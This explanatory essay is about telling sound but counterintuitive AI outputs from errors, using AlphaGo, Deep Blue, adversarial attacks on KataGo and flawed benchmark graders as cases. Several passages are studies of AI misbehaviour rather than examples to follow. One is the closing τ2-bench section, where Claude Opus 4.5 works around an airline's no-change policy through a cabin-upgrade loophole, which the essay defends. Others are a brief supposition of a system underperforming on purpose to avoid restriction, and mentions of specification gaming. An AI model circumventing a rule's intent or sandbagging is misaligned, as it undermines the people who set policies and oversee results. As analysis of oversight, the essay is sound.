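# Telling sound but counterintuitive AI outputs from genuine errors

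## What can lie behind an output that looks wrong

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes produce an output, such as a game move, a diagnosis or a plan, that experts think is an error. Some of these outputs later prove to be good choices that the experts had not understood. Others are errors, which people occasionally interpret as deep insights. The overseer, the person or system that must approve or reject an output, needs to tell the two apart, because rejecting a good output wastes the system's abilities and accepting a bad one can cause harm.

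Whether an output is an error depends on the objective people judge it by, such as winning the game, survival at 90 days, or profit within the law. An output is a genuine error if, given what the system could know, an available alternative would have served the agreed objective better. An output is sound but counterintuitive if competent people expect it to be bad, but it serves the agreed objective at least as well as what they would have chosen. Board games provide the clearest cases because the rules determine who has won, whereas doctors, managers, officials and soldiers often cannot agree on what counts as success.

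### Two games of Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of Go. In Go two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and compete for territory. AlphaGo won 4–1. One of the games includes a sound move that looked wrong, and another includes genuine errors.

AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Go players learn young to play it on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that players wondered whether the human operator placing AlphaGo's stones had misplaced this one. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour,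 alongside one from Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office. The colleague narrating the game there paused at the move and tried to work out the reason for it aloud, and the people watching were unsure for the next hour or two where the game was going. AlphaGo won, and Silver credits the stone with forming a pattern in the middle of the board that decided the game.

Three days later, in game 4, Lee was 0–3 down in the match and behind on the board when he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's in the centre, at move 78. AlphaGo then began to play strangely. Commentators had spent a week watching odd moves turn out well, and according to The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, they wondered whether these were mistakes or another strategy too deep for them to understand. They were mistakes, and Lee won the game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, posted at the time that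 AlphaGo went wrong at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

Nobody watching could easily have told the two cases apart during play. Both times, professionals were baffled and the program's estimate was favourable. Hassabis said that in game 2 AlphaGo's estimate was high from the middle of the game, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

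### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. Given a position, the policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value network predicts the winner. Google DeepMind explains that the system started from thousands of expert human games and later improved by playing against itself. During a game, the search follows the moves the policy network rates as likelier, then the likelier replies to them, many moves deep. The value network evaluates the positions at the ends of these lines, and the program uses these evaluations to rate the moves that led there. The result is a win probability, the program's estimate of its chance of winning from a position.

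Accounts of move 37 often repeat that AlphaGo gave it a chance of 1 in 10,000. That number estimated how likely a human player was to choose the move, not how good the move was. AlphaGo played it because its search followed the line further and rated the move highly. According to a forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Hassabis also gave a figure below 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78. If that report is right, two moves of very different merit had similarly low probabilities, as one would expect of a measure of rarity.

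A program's estimate of its position can be wrong because a search that spends little effort on unlikely moves can miss the one that matters. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the site Go Game Guru, suspected that in game 4 the critical line had dropped out of AlphaGo's search, so its estimate stayed high while its position was getting worse.

A system's objective can also explain a strange move. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Human players use a big lead as insurance against their own later mistakes, so a move that gives points away looks careless to them. This is why move 167 of game 2 looked like a blatant mistake to commentators. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game, suggested that such a slack-looking move might be better read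 as a declaration of victory.

The same rule produces ugly play once the program is losing. Mile Gu, a physicist whom 9to5Google quoted after game 4, pointed out that every reasonable move then has a low win probability, so the program drifts towards moves that reverse the game unless the opponent answers at exactly the right point. A professional will find that point, so these moves only put the program further behind. AlphaGo played a series of them between moves 87 and 101. A spectator who does not know which side is winning cannot tell whether the program is giving up points because it is ahead or gambling because it is behind.

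### What stronger programs make of moves 37 and 78

Anyone can now run a Go program stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee in 2016, and move 37 still looks good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviewed the game with KataGo, one of the strongest free programs, and found that KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move. KataGo's main developer considers the move less important than its reputation suggests. He reports that the program's evaluation hardly changes at move 37, that Lee's reply was fine, and that other moves were about as good. He also says the policy network of a recent KataGo gives the move a probability of roughly 25%. KataGo learned by playing itself, so a move that is rare among people can be ordinary for the program.

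Contrary to legend, move 37 did not change the course of the game, but it was a good move that people did not expect. It therefore counts as sound but counterintuitive, because the definition only requires an output to do at least as well as what the experts would have chosen.

Move 78 has fared worse under later analysis. On the day, Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* reported that commentators found it brilliant. Michael Redmond, the American professional who commentated on the match in English, reviewed the game with members of the DeepMind team that evening. By the next day, he was convinced that the move "didn't actually work", though it had somehow drawn a fatal mistake from AlphaGo, according to Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016). In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo's analysis still has AlphaGo comfortably ahead after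 the move.

*Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero for analysis* describes an amateur's experiment with another program, Leela Zero. The experimenter set up the position just before move 78 and let the program search it for about five million playouts, each a single pass down a line of moves. Leela Zero gave AlphaGo a more than 80% chance of winning, and its search never explored Lee's move. The experimenter then played that move and had Leela Zero take both sides. As Black, it repeated AlphaGo's replies until move 83, where it chose differently. It then avoided the collapse that AlphaGo had suffered, and White did not win.

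A commenter in the thread adds that some professionals said during the live broadcast that Black could refute Lee's move by answering at L10. AlphaGo answered next to it, at K10. The commenter also recalls the professionals thinking that the move might have worked if Lee had prepared it with another exchange first.

The Leela Zero test used a small network, and a program that could not find the move may not evaluate it reliably. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, gives its finding in one sentence. A professional's review and two different programs still reach the same conclusion, though this is not proof, and Lee has never claimed more for the move. In 2019 he told an interviewer that it "was not a move that should be countered straightforwardly" and attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo's response, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Courthouse News. Neowin's *One of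 the biggest Go players retires* has a longer version of the remark, in which Lee adds that the same sort of bug persists in Fine Art, a later Chinese program that can give strong humans a two-stone start, and that when it loses, it loses in a strange way.

AlphaGo certainly erred, but it is less clear where. Hassabis dated the mistake to move 79, yet Leela Zero made the same reply at 79 and held the game. If that test is sound, AlphaGo's replies from move 83 onwards did more of the damage.

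### Deep Blue's 44th move

People also make the opposite mistake of taking a fault for deep insight. The usual example is the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, and IBM's Deep Blue, though accounts of it conflate two of the games.

Kasparov won game 1, on 3 May, in 45 moves, but Deep Blue's 44th, a rook move, puzzled him. According to *Man vs Machine*, an encyclopedia-style text on Kasparov's website, he attributed it to superior intelligence. The move allegedly came from a bug, with the program falling back on a fail-safe when it couldn't choose a move. *Man vs Machine* credits the statistician Nate Silver with the theory that Kasparov mistook the counterintuitive move for a sign of deep calculation and lost game 2 the next day because of it. Silver was inferring Kasparov's state of mind, so his explanation should be treated only as a theory.

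Deep Blue won game 2 with play so unlike a machine's that Kasparov accused IBM of cheating. TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* combines this with the bug story, suggesting that the game 2 move that made him suspect cheating may have been the one the program picked at random. The combined version is a better story because a random move beats the world champion at the board. If the games are kept separate, the reported bug came in a game that Deep Blue lost one move later, and any harm it did Kasparov came through his opinion of the machine.

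He had some reason for that opinion. In the first game of their earlier match, in 1996, Deep Blue had pushed a pawn to where Kasparov could take it, with nothing obvious in return. In an essay quoted by TIME, he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move" and wrote that he could smell a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would regain the material. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell of IBM says the 1997 version searched 100 to 200 million positions a second, usually six to eight pairs of moves ahead. One strange move had turned out to rest on deep calculation, and if Silver is right, Kasparov assumed the same of the next one. The commentators on game 4 in Seoul similarly treated AlphaGo almost as if it had instrumental efficiency, which means that no strategy you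 can think of would achieve the system's objective better than the one it chooses.

### The possible explanations

A strange output may be a genuine error or may be sound for reasons that are hard to see, but there are other possibilities. The scoring may be wrong, people may want different things, or a good result may have no good reason behind it. In the table below, the examples of specification gaming and of a disputed objective come from Dharna and colleagues, while the example of grading error is invented.

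| Explanation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine error | The output is worse, by the agreed objective and on what the system could know, than an alternative open to it. | AlphaGo's moves 87 to 101 in game 4. |
| Sound but counterintuitive output | Competent people expect it to be bad, and it serves the agreed objective at least as well as their own choice. | AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2. |
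| Specification gaming (also reward hacking) | The system does well by the stated score in a way its designers did not intend. | A cleaning robot, scored on visible clutter, hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. |
| Grading error | A correct output gets marked wrong, or a wrong one correct, because the test or answer key is faulty. | A misprint in the answer key turns a right answer in arithmetic into a wrong one. |
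| Disputed objective | The output is good by one aim and bad by another, and people disagree about which counts. | Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, sent no messages to players it was about to betray. |
| Lucky accident | The output serves the objective by chance, and nothing in how the system chose it made that likely. | A fail-safe picks a chess move at random and happens to hit the best one. |

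Each explanation needs a different response. After a genuine error, someone has to improve the system or overrule it. When an output is sound but counterintuitive, experts can learn from it. If the system has gamed its specification, the designers need to fix the scoring rule, because retraining against the same rule would only make the system better at the wrong thing. If the grading was wrong, the answer key needs to be replaced. Technical work can't settle a dispute over the objective. A Diplomacy player who cares only about winning will admire Cicero's silence, while one who also expects candour from an ally will not, though both understand the game correctly. A lucky accident is the easiest to misclassify, because people see the good result and are inclined to trust whatever produced it.

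These categories can overlap. Specification gaming is hard to separate from a disputed objective when the designers never agreed on what they wanted. The robot's hiding of clutter is sound by the stated score but an error by the intended one, so nobody can classify it without saying which objective they mean. A fault in the program also doesn't always make the output worse. If every move open to Deep Blue at move 44 of game 1 was losing, the fail-safe did almost no harm and its move was hardly an error by the objective of winning, though the program still needed fixing.

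A system might also do badly on purpose, for instance if a low score would help it avoid a restriction, and from the outside that would look like a genuine error.

### Judging a choice apart from its result

It is tempting to let the result decide: move 37 won, so it was good. But the definitions above judge an output on what the system could know when it chose, and the result adds luck and other people's mistakes. The usual way to separate them is to define the quality of a choice as its expected value. For a choice *a*, made on information *I*,

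V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *I*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the ways *s* that things might turn out, P is the probability of each given the information, and U is how well the objective is met. In Go, U is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so V is simply the true win probability, the quantity that the program's estimate tries to match. The choice with the higher V is the better one. It still loses sometimes: a move that wins 99% of the time loses one game in a hundred, and the loss leaves the decision as good as it was.

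A player can make a bad choice and still win. On its 44th move in game 2 against Kasparov, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Kasparov could then have forced a draw by checking the king endlessly, but he missed this and resigned, so Deep Blue won the game despite its error. His friends told him about the draw the next morning.

Move 78 is harder to classify. It fails against the best reply, and Kim's *Lee Sedol* reports that Lee said in a 2020 television interview that he won the game because luck was on his side. But he was well behind, and when every move loses against perfect play, the sensible choice is the one whose refutation the opponent is least likely to find. AlphaGo had beaten him three times running, yet it missed the refutation of this move. The move was wrong as a claim about the position but is hard to fault as a decision by a player in his situation. AlphaGo's gambles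 later in the game followed similar reasoning with a much worse estimate of the opponent, since they relied on replies that no professional would play.

People often dislike a choice that is good on average but can lose badly. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, described an example to Dharna and colleagues. Diplodocus, a Meta program that plays the version of Diplomacy without talk, opened as Germany by building fleets and leaving its western border weak to France, and it got very good results. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, himself included, would improve their average results by copying it. He still does not play the full opening because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Someone who saw only one of the games in which France attacked would call the opening a blunder.

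Lee and AlphaGo played each position only once, and a single result is weak evidence of whether a move was sound. Suppose a strange move is either sound, giving a 55% chance of winning, or a mistake, giving 45%, and an observer initially considers both equally likely. One win multiplies the odds that the move is sound by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, which raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 55%. A loss cancels that gain. To reach 95% confidence, the observer needs 15 more wins than losses, which takes around 150 games if the move is sound.

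## How far a system's record should count in its favour

A strong record is evidence that a strange output is sound. Once AlphaGo had won two games with moves that professionals took for mistakes, spectators had good reason to doubt the professionals. The weight a record deserves depends on how often the system errs in similar situations and on how well the person objecting can recognise an error.

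### Deferring to a stronger player

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, argued for deferring to AlphaGo in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), which he wrote after game 2 and posted while AlphaGo was winning game 3. He argues that if you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that X was worse than you thought or that Y was better, not that AlphaGo blundered. He compares a spectator who claims to have spotted an AlphaGo mistake to someone who claims to see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. That person's argument may sound reasonable, but we start out suspecting very strongly that it is wrong.

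This inference assumes that the program is instrumentally efficient. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines this property relative to a particular judge and within a particular domain. An efficient system can still play imperfectly, as long as you can't find the better move yourself. The entry also defines epistemic efficiency, which means that you can't predict whether the system's estimates will be too high or too low.

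Even in chess, how far a system's record should count depends on who is judging. Arbital advises an ordinary person to treat a modern chess program as efficient, because it will make no mistake that such a person could recognise as one. It makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think, and it says that a move that looks like an error need not be secretly clever. Yudkowsky's essay makes the stronger claim that the argument holds for machine chess without amendment, and it dismisses the idea that even the smartest human could see a flaw with the naked eye. The two texts conflict less than they first seem to, since a grandmaster with hours to think is doing more than glancing at the board, but Arbital's narrower claim is safer. It also fits the overseer's problem better, because a club player and a grandmaster can rightly give different weight to their own doubts about the same move.

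Arbital finds hardly any efficient agents outside games. Companies, for example, often persist for years in mistakes that many investors recognise, and their share price jumps when they stop. A commenter on the page applied the test to Google Maps and guessed that a route that looks stupid is actually stupid about 40% of the time.

After AlphaGo lost game 4 in Seoul, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of his essay saying that the defeat had surprised him and had at least partly invalidated the essay. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow but a few were actually stupid. He suggested the name "Kasparov Window" for machine play that is partly superhuman but flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes defeat, and he conceded that this window might be wider than he had thought.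 A spectator who always sides with a program in this window will be right about a move like 37 but wrong about the moves that lost game 4.

### How much an objection should count

An overseer needs to estimate how likely a reviewer's objection is to be right, which depends partly on how often the system errs. In an invented example, a reviewer objects to 60% of a system's errors and 8% of its sound moves. If 2% of the moves are errors, then 10,000 moves contain 200 errors and 9,800 sound moves. The reviewer objects to 120 of the errors and 784 of the sound moves, so about 13% of the objections are right. If 30% of the moves are errors, the same reviewer objects to 1,800 errors and 560 sound moves, and about 76% of the objections are right.

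In general, let *e* be the share of moves that are errors, *h* the share of errors the reviewer objects to, and *f* the share of sound moves the reviewer objects to. Then

P(error | objection) = *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

The table below applies this to the same reviewer and to an expert who catches just as many errors but objects to only 1% of sound moves.

| Share of moves that are errors | Reviewer's objection is right | Expert's objection is right |
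|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 23% |
| 2% | 13% | 55% |
| 12% | 51% | 89% |
| 30% | 76% | 96% |

If the system has a 2% error rate, the overseer should usually side with the system against the reviewer, but slightly favour the expert over the system. Instrumental efficiency is the extreme case, in which the reviewer never finds a move that is really better, so *h* is zero and every objection is wrong.

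An objection that is probably wrong can still be worth following up. The reviewer's objection raises the chance of an error from 2% to 13%, which is enough to justify a second look if checking takes little effort and an error would do serious harm. The reviewer's silence is weaker evidence. It lowers the chance only from 2% to 0.9%, because the reviewer misses 40% of the errors.

*e* has to be the error rate for positions like the current one, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose the 2% average comes from a 1% error rate in 98% of positions and a 51% error rate in the other 2%. If the reviewer is equally skilled throughout, an objection is right about 7% of the time in the common positions and 89% of the time in the rare ones. An overseer who knows only the average would put the chance that the objection is right at 13% in both.

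### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo turned out to have rare positions of this sort. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the numbers inside the network, and it used that network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. Because the adversary started by playing at random and would have lost almost every game to a strong opponent, the researchers first set it against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

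The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers stopped this by restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it, a loss that a human player would avoid.

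Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before choosing a move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

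The Go program KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversarial program weak enough for amateurs to beat, so strength against most opponents doesn't guarantee strength against all of them. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, so KataGo's exploitability is at least as great as its losses to this program.

KataGo's win probability stayed above 99% for most of a typical losing game, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. Anyone who knows about the ring attack can predict that this estimate is too high. So in these positions, KataGo lacks both kinds of efficiency relative to ordinary players.

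People can also carry out the attack. An expert Go player on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

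The 97% figure measures how often KataGo loses to an opponent trained to find its weakness, not how often it errs in general. Nobody noticed the weakness for years, which suggests that such rings seldom decide ordinary games. KataGo's record is therefore good evidence about positions that arise in normal play, but poor evidence about those an opponent has steered towards on purpose.

### Attempts to repair it

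KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting versions and two further defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to beat each new attack before the adversary looked for the next. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual network design. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

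| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

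In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing.

Training KataGo on an attack protected it against that attack. After nine rounds it beat all the earlier adversaries, losing only a few percent of games. More search also helped. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But new variants of the ring usually succeeded, although people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that faces only its own style of play is unlikely to explore such positions.

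A developer can show that a repaired program no longer loses to last year's attack, but the program may still lose to a slightly different one. An overseer should therefore be careful with a record that includes a repair.

Both papers study a single game, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go looked like a game in which a system would be robust, because the programs play far above human level and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. The defences date from 2024 and earlier, so newer versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

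### A professional's series win in 2026

In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had become the first human to defeat KataGo. But people using the ring attack had beaten KataGo years before the July match. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) more carefully calls the result the first official series win over KataGo under the competition's conditions.

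Those conditions favoured Shin. He had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He had five hours plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. He lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

AI analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning from the start of the deciding game, equivalent to a lead of about 18.5 points. Yet before the organisers invited him, he had never won a practice game with two stones, though he had never lost one with three, he told reporters in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*. His chances also briefly passed 99% in the first game, before he made a critical error in a corner and had to resign, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo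 2-1*. The 99% is probably the chance that a player of about the program's own strength would win from that position. It was a poor forecast for a human who still had to play some 200 moves against KataGo.

In the last game Shin avoided complicated fights, built territory and protected his lead, and nothing in the reports suggests that he found a blind spot in KataGo. Before the series he had called an even game impossible to win, and afterwards he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. A player who starts 18 points ahead can play worse than the program all game and still win, so the result does little to show whether a strange KataGo move is an error.

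### Why the record of a language model transfers badly

A Go program's record comes from one task with one scoring rule, but a language model answers questions about almost anything, so an overseer often has to judge a strange output on a task that the model's record doesn't cover.

A person's record helps us judge their next answer because we know roughly where people make mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge and that one mistake in calculus usually comes with others. People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and someone who can't do calculus will often say so. We can therefore trust someone who solves hard problems to solve easier ones in the same field. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors come at seemingly random times and don't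 cluster around particular topics, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Models also express the same confidence when they are wrong as when they are right.

If this is right, correct answers to hard questions do not show that the easy steps in between are correct, and long answers become risky. An answer with 20 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of error, has about a 33% chance of containing at least one wrong step. Small changes to a question's wording can also produce wildly different answers, so a good record on one phrasing may not hold for another. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking the model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers.

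If a system's errors were literally spread evenly across topics, its record on some topics would be a good guide to its reliability on others, because the same average error rate would apply to all of them. KataGo's known failures are instead concentrated in a kind of position that nobody had thought to examine. Schneier and Sanders argue from examples and give no error rates, so their essay cannot show which pattern better describes language models, and the models have changed since they wrote it in January 2025. In either case, an overseer's knowledge of human mistakes is a poor guide to where a model will go wrong.

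The value of a reviewer's objection also varies more with language models than in Go. Some of their errors are obvious to anyone, such as a chatbot's advice to add glue to pizza. People catch nearly all errors of this kind and rarely mistake a sound answer for one, so *h* is high and *f* is low. An objection should then count heavily, even against a model with an excellent average. When a question is at the limit of the reviewer's knowledge, *h* falls and *f* rises, and the model's record should count for more if it comes from similar questions.

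### Which cases people remember

The famous cases are a poor sample for estimating any of these rates. Move 37 is well known because it looked wrong and AlphaGo went on to win. Few people write about a strange move that loses the game. Suppose a system makes 100 strange moves, of which 20 are sound and 80 are errors. If people retell half of the sound ones and one in 40 of the errors, they retell ten sound moves and two errors. Someone who had heard only those stories would think that about 83% of strange moves are sound, when the true share is 20%.

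Timing can have the same effect. Yudkowsky wrote his essay when AlphaGo had won every game of the match so far, and the evidence looked different after it lost game 4.

Other collections over-represent failures. People share a chatbot's advice to eat rocks because it is funny, but rarely share its thousands of dull correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary to find games that KataGo would lose, so a reader who knew KataGo only from their paper would badly underrate it.

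An overseer can avoid this problem by having the reviewer record every objection before anyone knows how the output turned out, then having someone check every output that drew an objection and a random sample of the rest. If the checkers judge these outputs correctly, the results give estimates of *e*, *h* and *f* for that system and that reviewer. With few objections, the estimates are very uncertain. If 2 of a reviewer's first 15 objections prove right, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's long-run success rate runs from about 2% to 40%.

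## Checking the grader and the scoring rule first

A system's error count depends on who or what graded its outputs. A faulty test can mark a correct answer wrong, so when a system appears to fail, the overseer should check the test first. The overseer should also compare apparent successes with what the people who set the task wanted, because a high score can come from something they never intended.

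Checking the test matters more as systems improve. Suppose 5% of the problems in a test have a faulty answer key that rejects correct answers. A system that really solves 20% of the problems will fail about 81 in 100, and only one of those failures will be the key's fault. A system that really solves 95% will fail about ten, and nearly half of those will be the key's fault. In general, if *s* is the share of problems the system really solves and *q* is the share with a faulty key, and the system does equally well on both kinds, then

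P(answer was correct | marked wrong) = *sq* / (1 − *s* + *sq*).

### Correct answers marked wrong

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program usually grades. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for programming, has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault or missing feature and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write the change. The grading program then runs tests that the model can't see, and the change has to pass all of them. Some tests check that the change solves the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

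In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500 that seemed fair for a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

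In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem is to make a diagram-drawing tool show type information. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One such problem came from a fix for three faults in a mathematical function, but its description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

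The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and the auditors did not examine the other 362. Even so, the 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem except those would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent limit on the models' ability may therefore have come from the tests.

Passes are also worth checking, because some models passed the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, includes the detail that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. This information apparently came from release notes in its training data. An honest solution by a programmer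 who had never seen the real fix would have failed the same test.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

Answer keys in mathematics can also be wrong, even when experts write them. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. After a human review, Epoch AI's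 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported in June that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Before FrontierMath's answers were audited, anyone who saw a model disagree with one would reasonably have sided with the mathematicians. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar. Some of the increase presumably came from right answers that the old key had rejected, and some from removing problems that had no usable answer.

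A grader that works well for weak systems can work badly for strong ones, as CORE-Bench shows. The benchmark gives an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs, the code and data from a scientific paper, and the agent has to run the code and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 42% with the benchmark team's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. With Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Nicholas Carlini, who had run the Claude Code test, then found grading errors. The team checked eight tasks by hand, accepted the model's answers and removed a ninth task because the web address for its data no longer worked. These changes raised the score to 95%.

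Some of these errors came from the scoring rule. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of another run. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, the usual interval is about *m* ± 5*d*. If the code gives the same number each time, *d* is zero and the interval has no width, so an answer that differs only in the last decimal place counts as wrong. Other tasks were vague enough to allow a second valid interpretation or method, which the grader rejected.

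When the best agents scored around 20%, most failures were real, so few people had reason to notice any of this. The jump from 42% to 78% came from the scaffold rather than the grading, and the benchmark team was unsure why it was so large. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with the team's scaffold than with Claude Code, so neither scaffold was better in every case. An overseer who sees a capable system fail should therefore check the tools and instructions it was given, as well as the answer key.

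### The airline that did not allow changes

A grader can also reject an output when people disagree about whether it is right. In τ2-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, an agent talks to simulated customers and changes their bookings while following a written policy. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights, so when a customer asked for such a change, the answer key expected the agent to refuse.

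Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes two ways Claude Opus 4.5 found to help instead. In some conversations it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification. In others it upgraded the customer to a cabin where the policy allowed flight changes, changed the flights, and sometimes moved the customer back down afterwards. The model appeared to act out of sympathy. When one customer needed new flights after a death in the family, it called the situation heartbreaking in its chain of thought.

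Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* shows how the model arrived at the cabin upgrade. Under the policy, all reservations, basic economy included, "can change cabin without changing the flights". The model first noted that it could not change a basic economy flight. It then noticed the sentence about cabins and worked out that it could upgrade the customer first and change the flights second. It recognised that this would cost the customer more. The benchmark counted the result as a failure.

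Anthropic described the episode differently in two documents. The launch announcement calls the solution insightful and legitimate, but adds that finding clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card calls the solution a loophole that led to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent.

There is a good case that this is good service. The policy allows each step and doesn't forbid taking them in that order. The airline collects the higher fare and keeps a grateful passenger. If basic economy is cheap because it is inflexible, a customer who upgrades has paid for flexibility like everyone else in the better cabin. An airline might commend a human employee who knew the rules well enough to suggest this.

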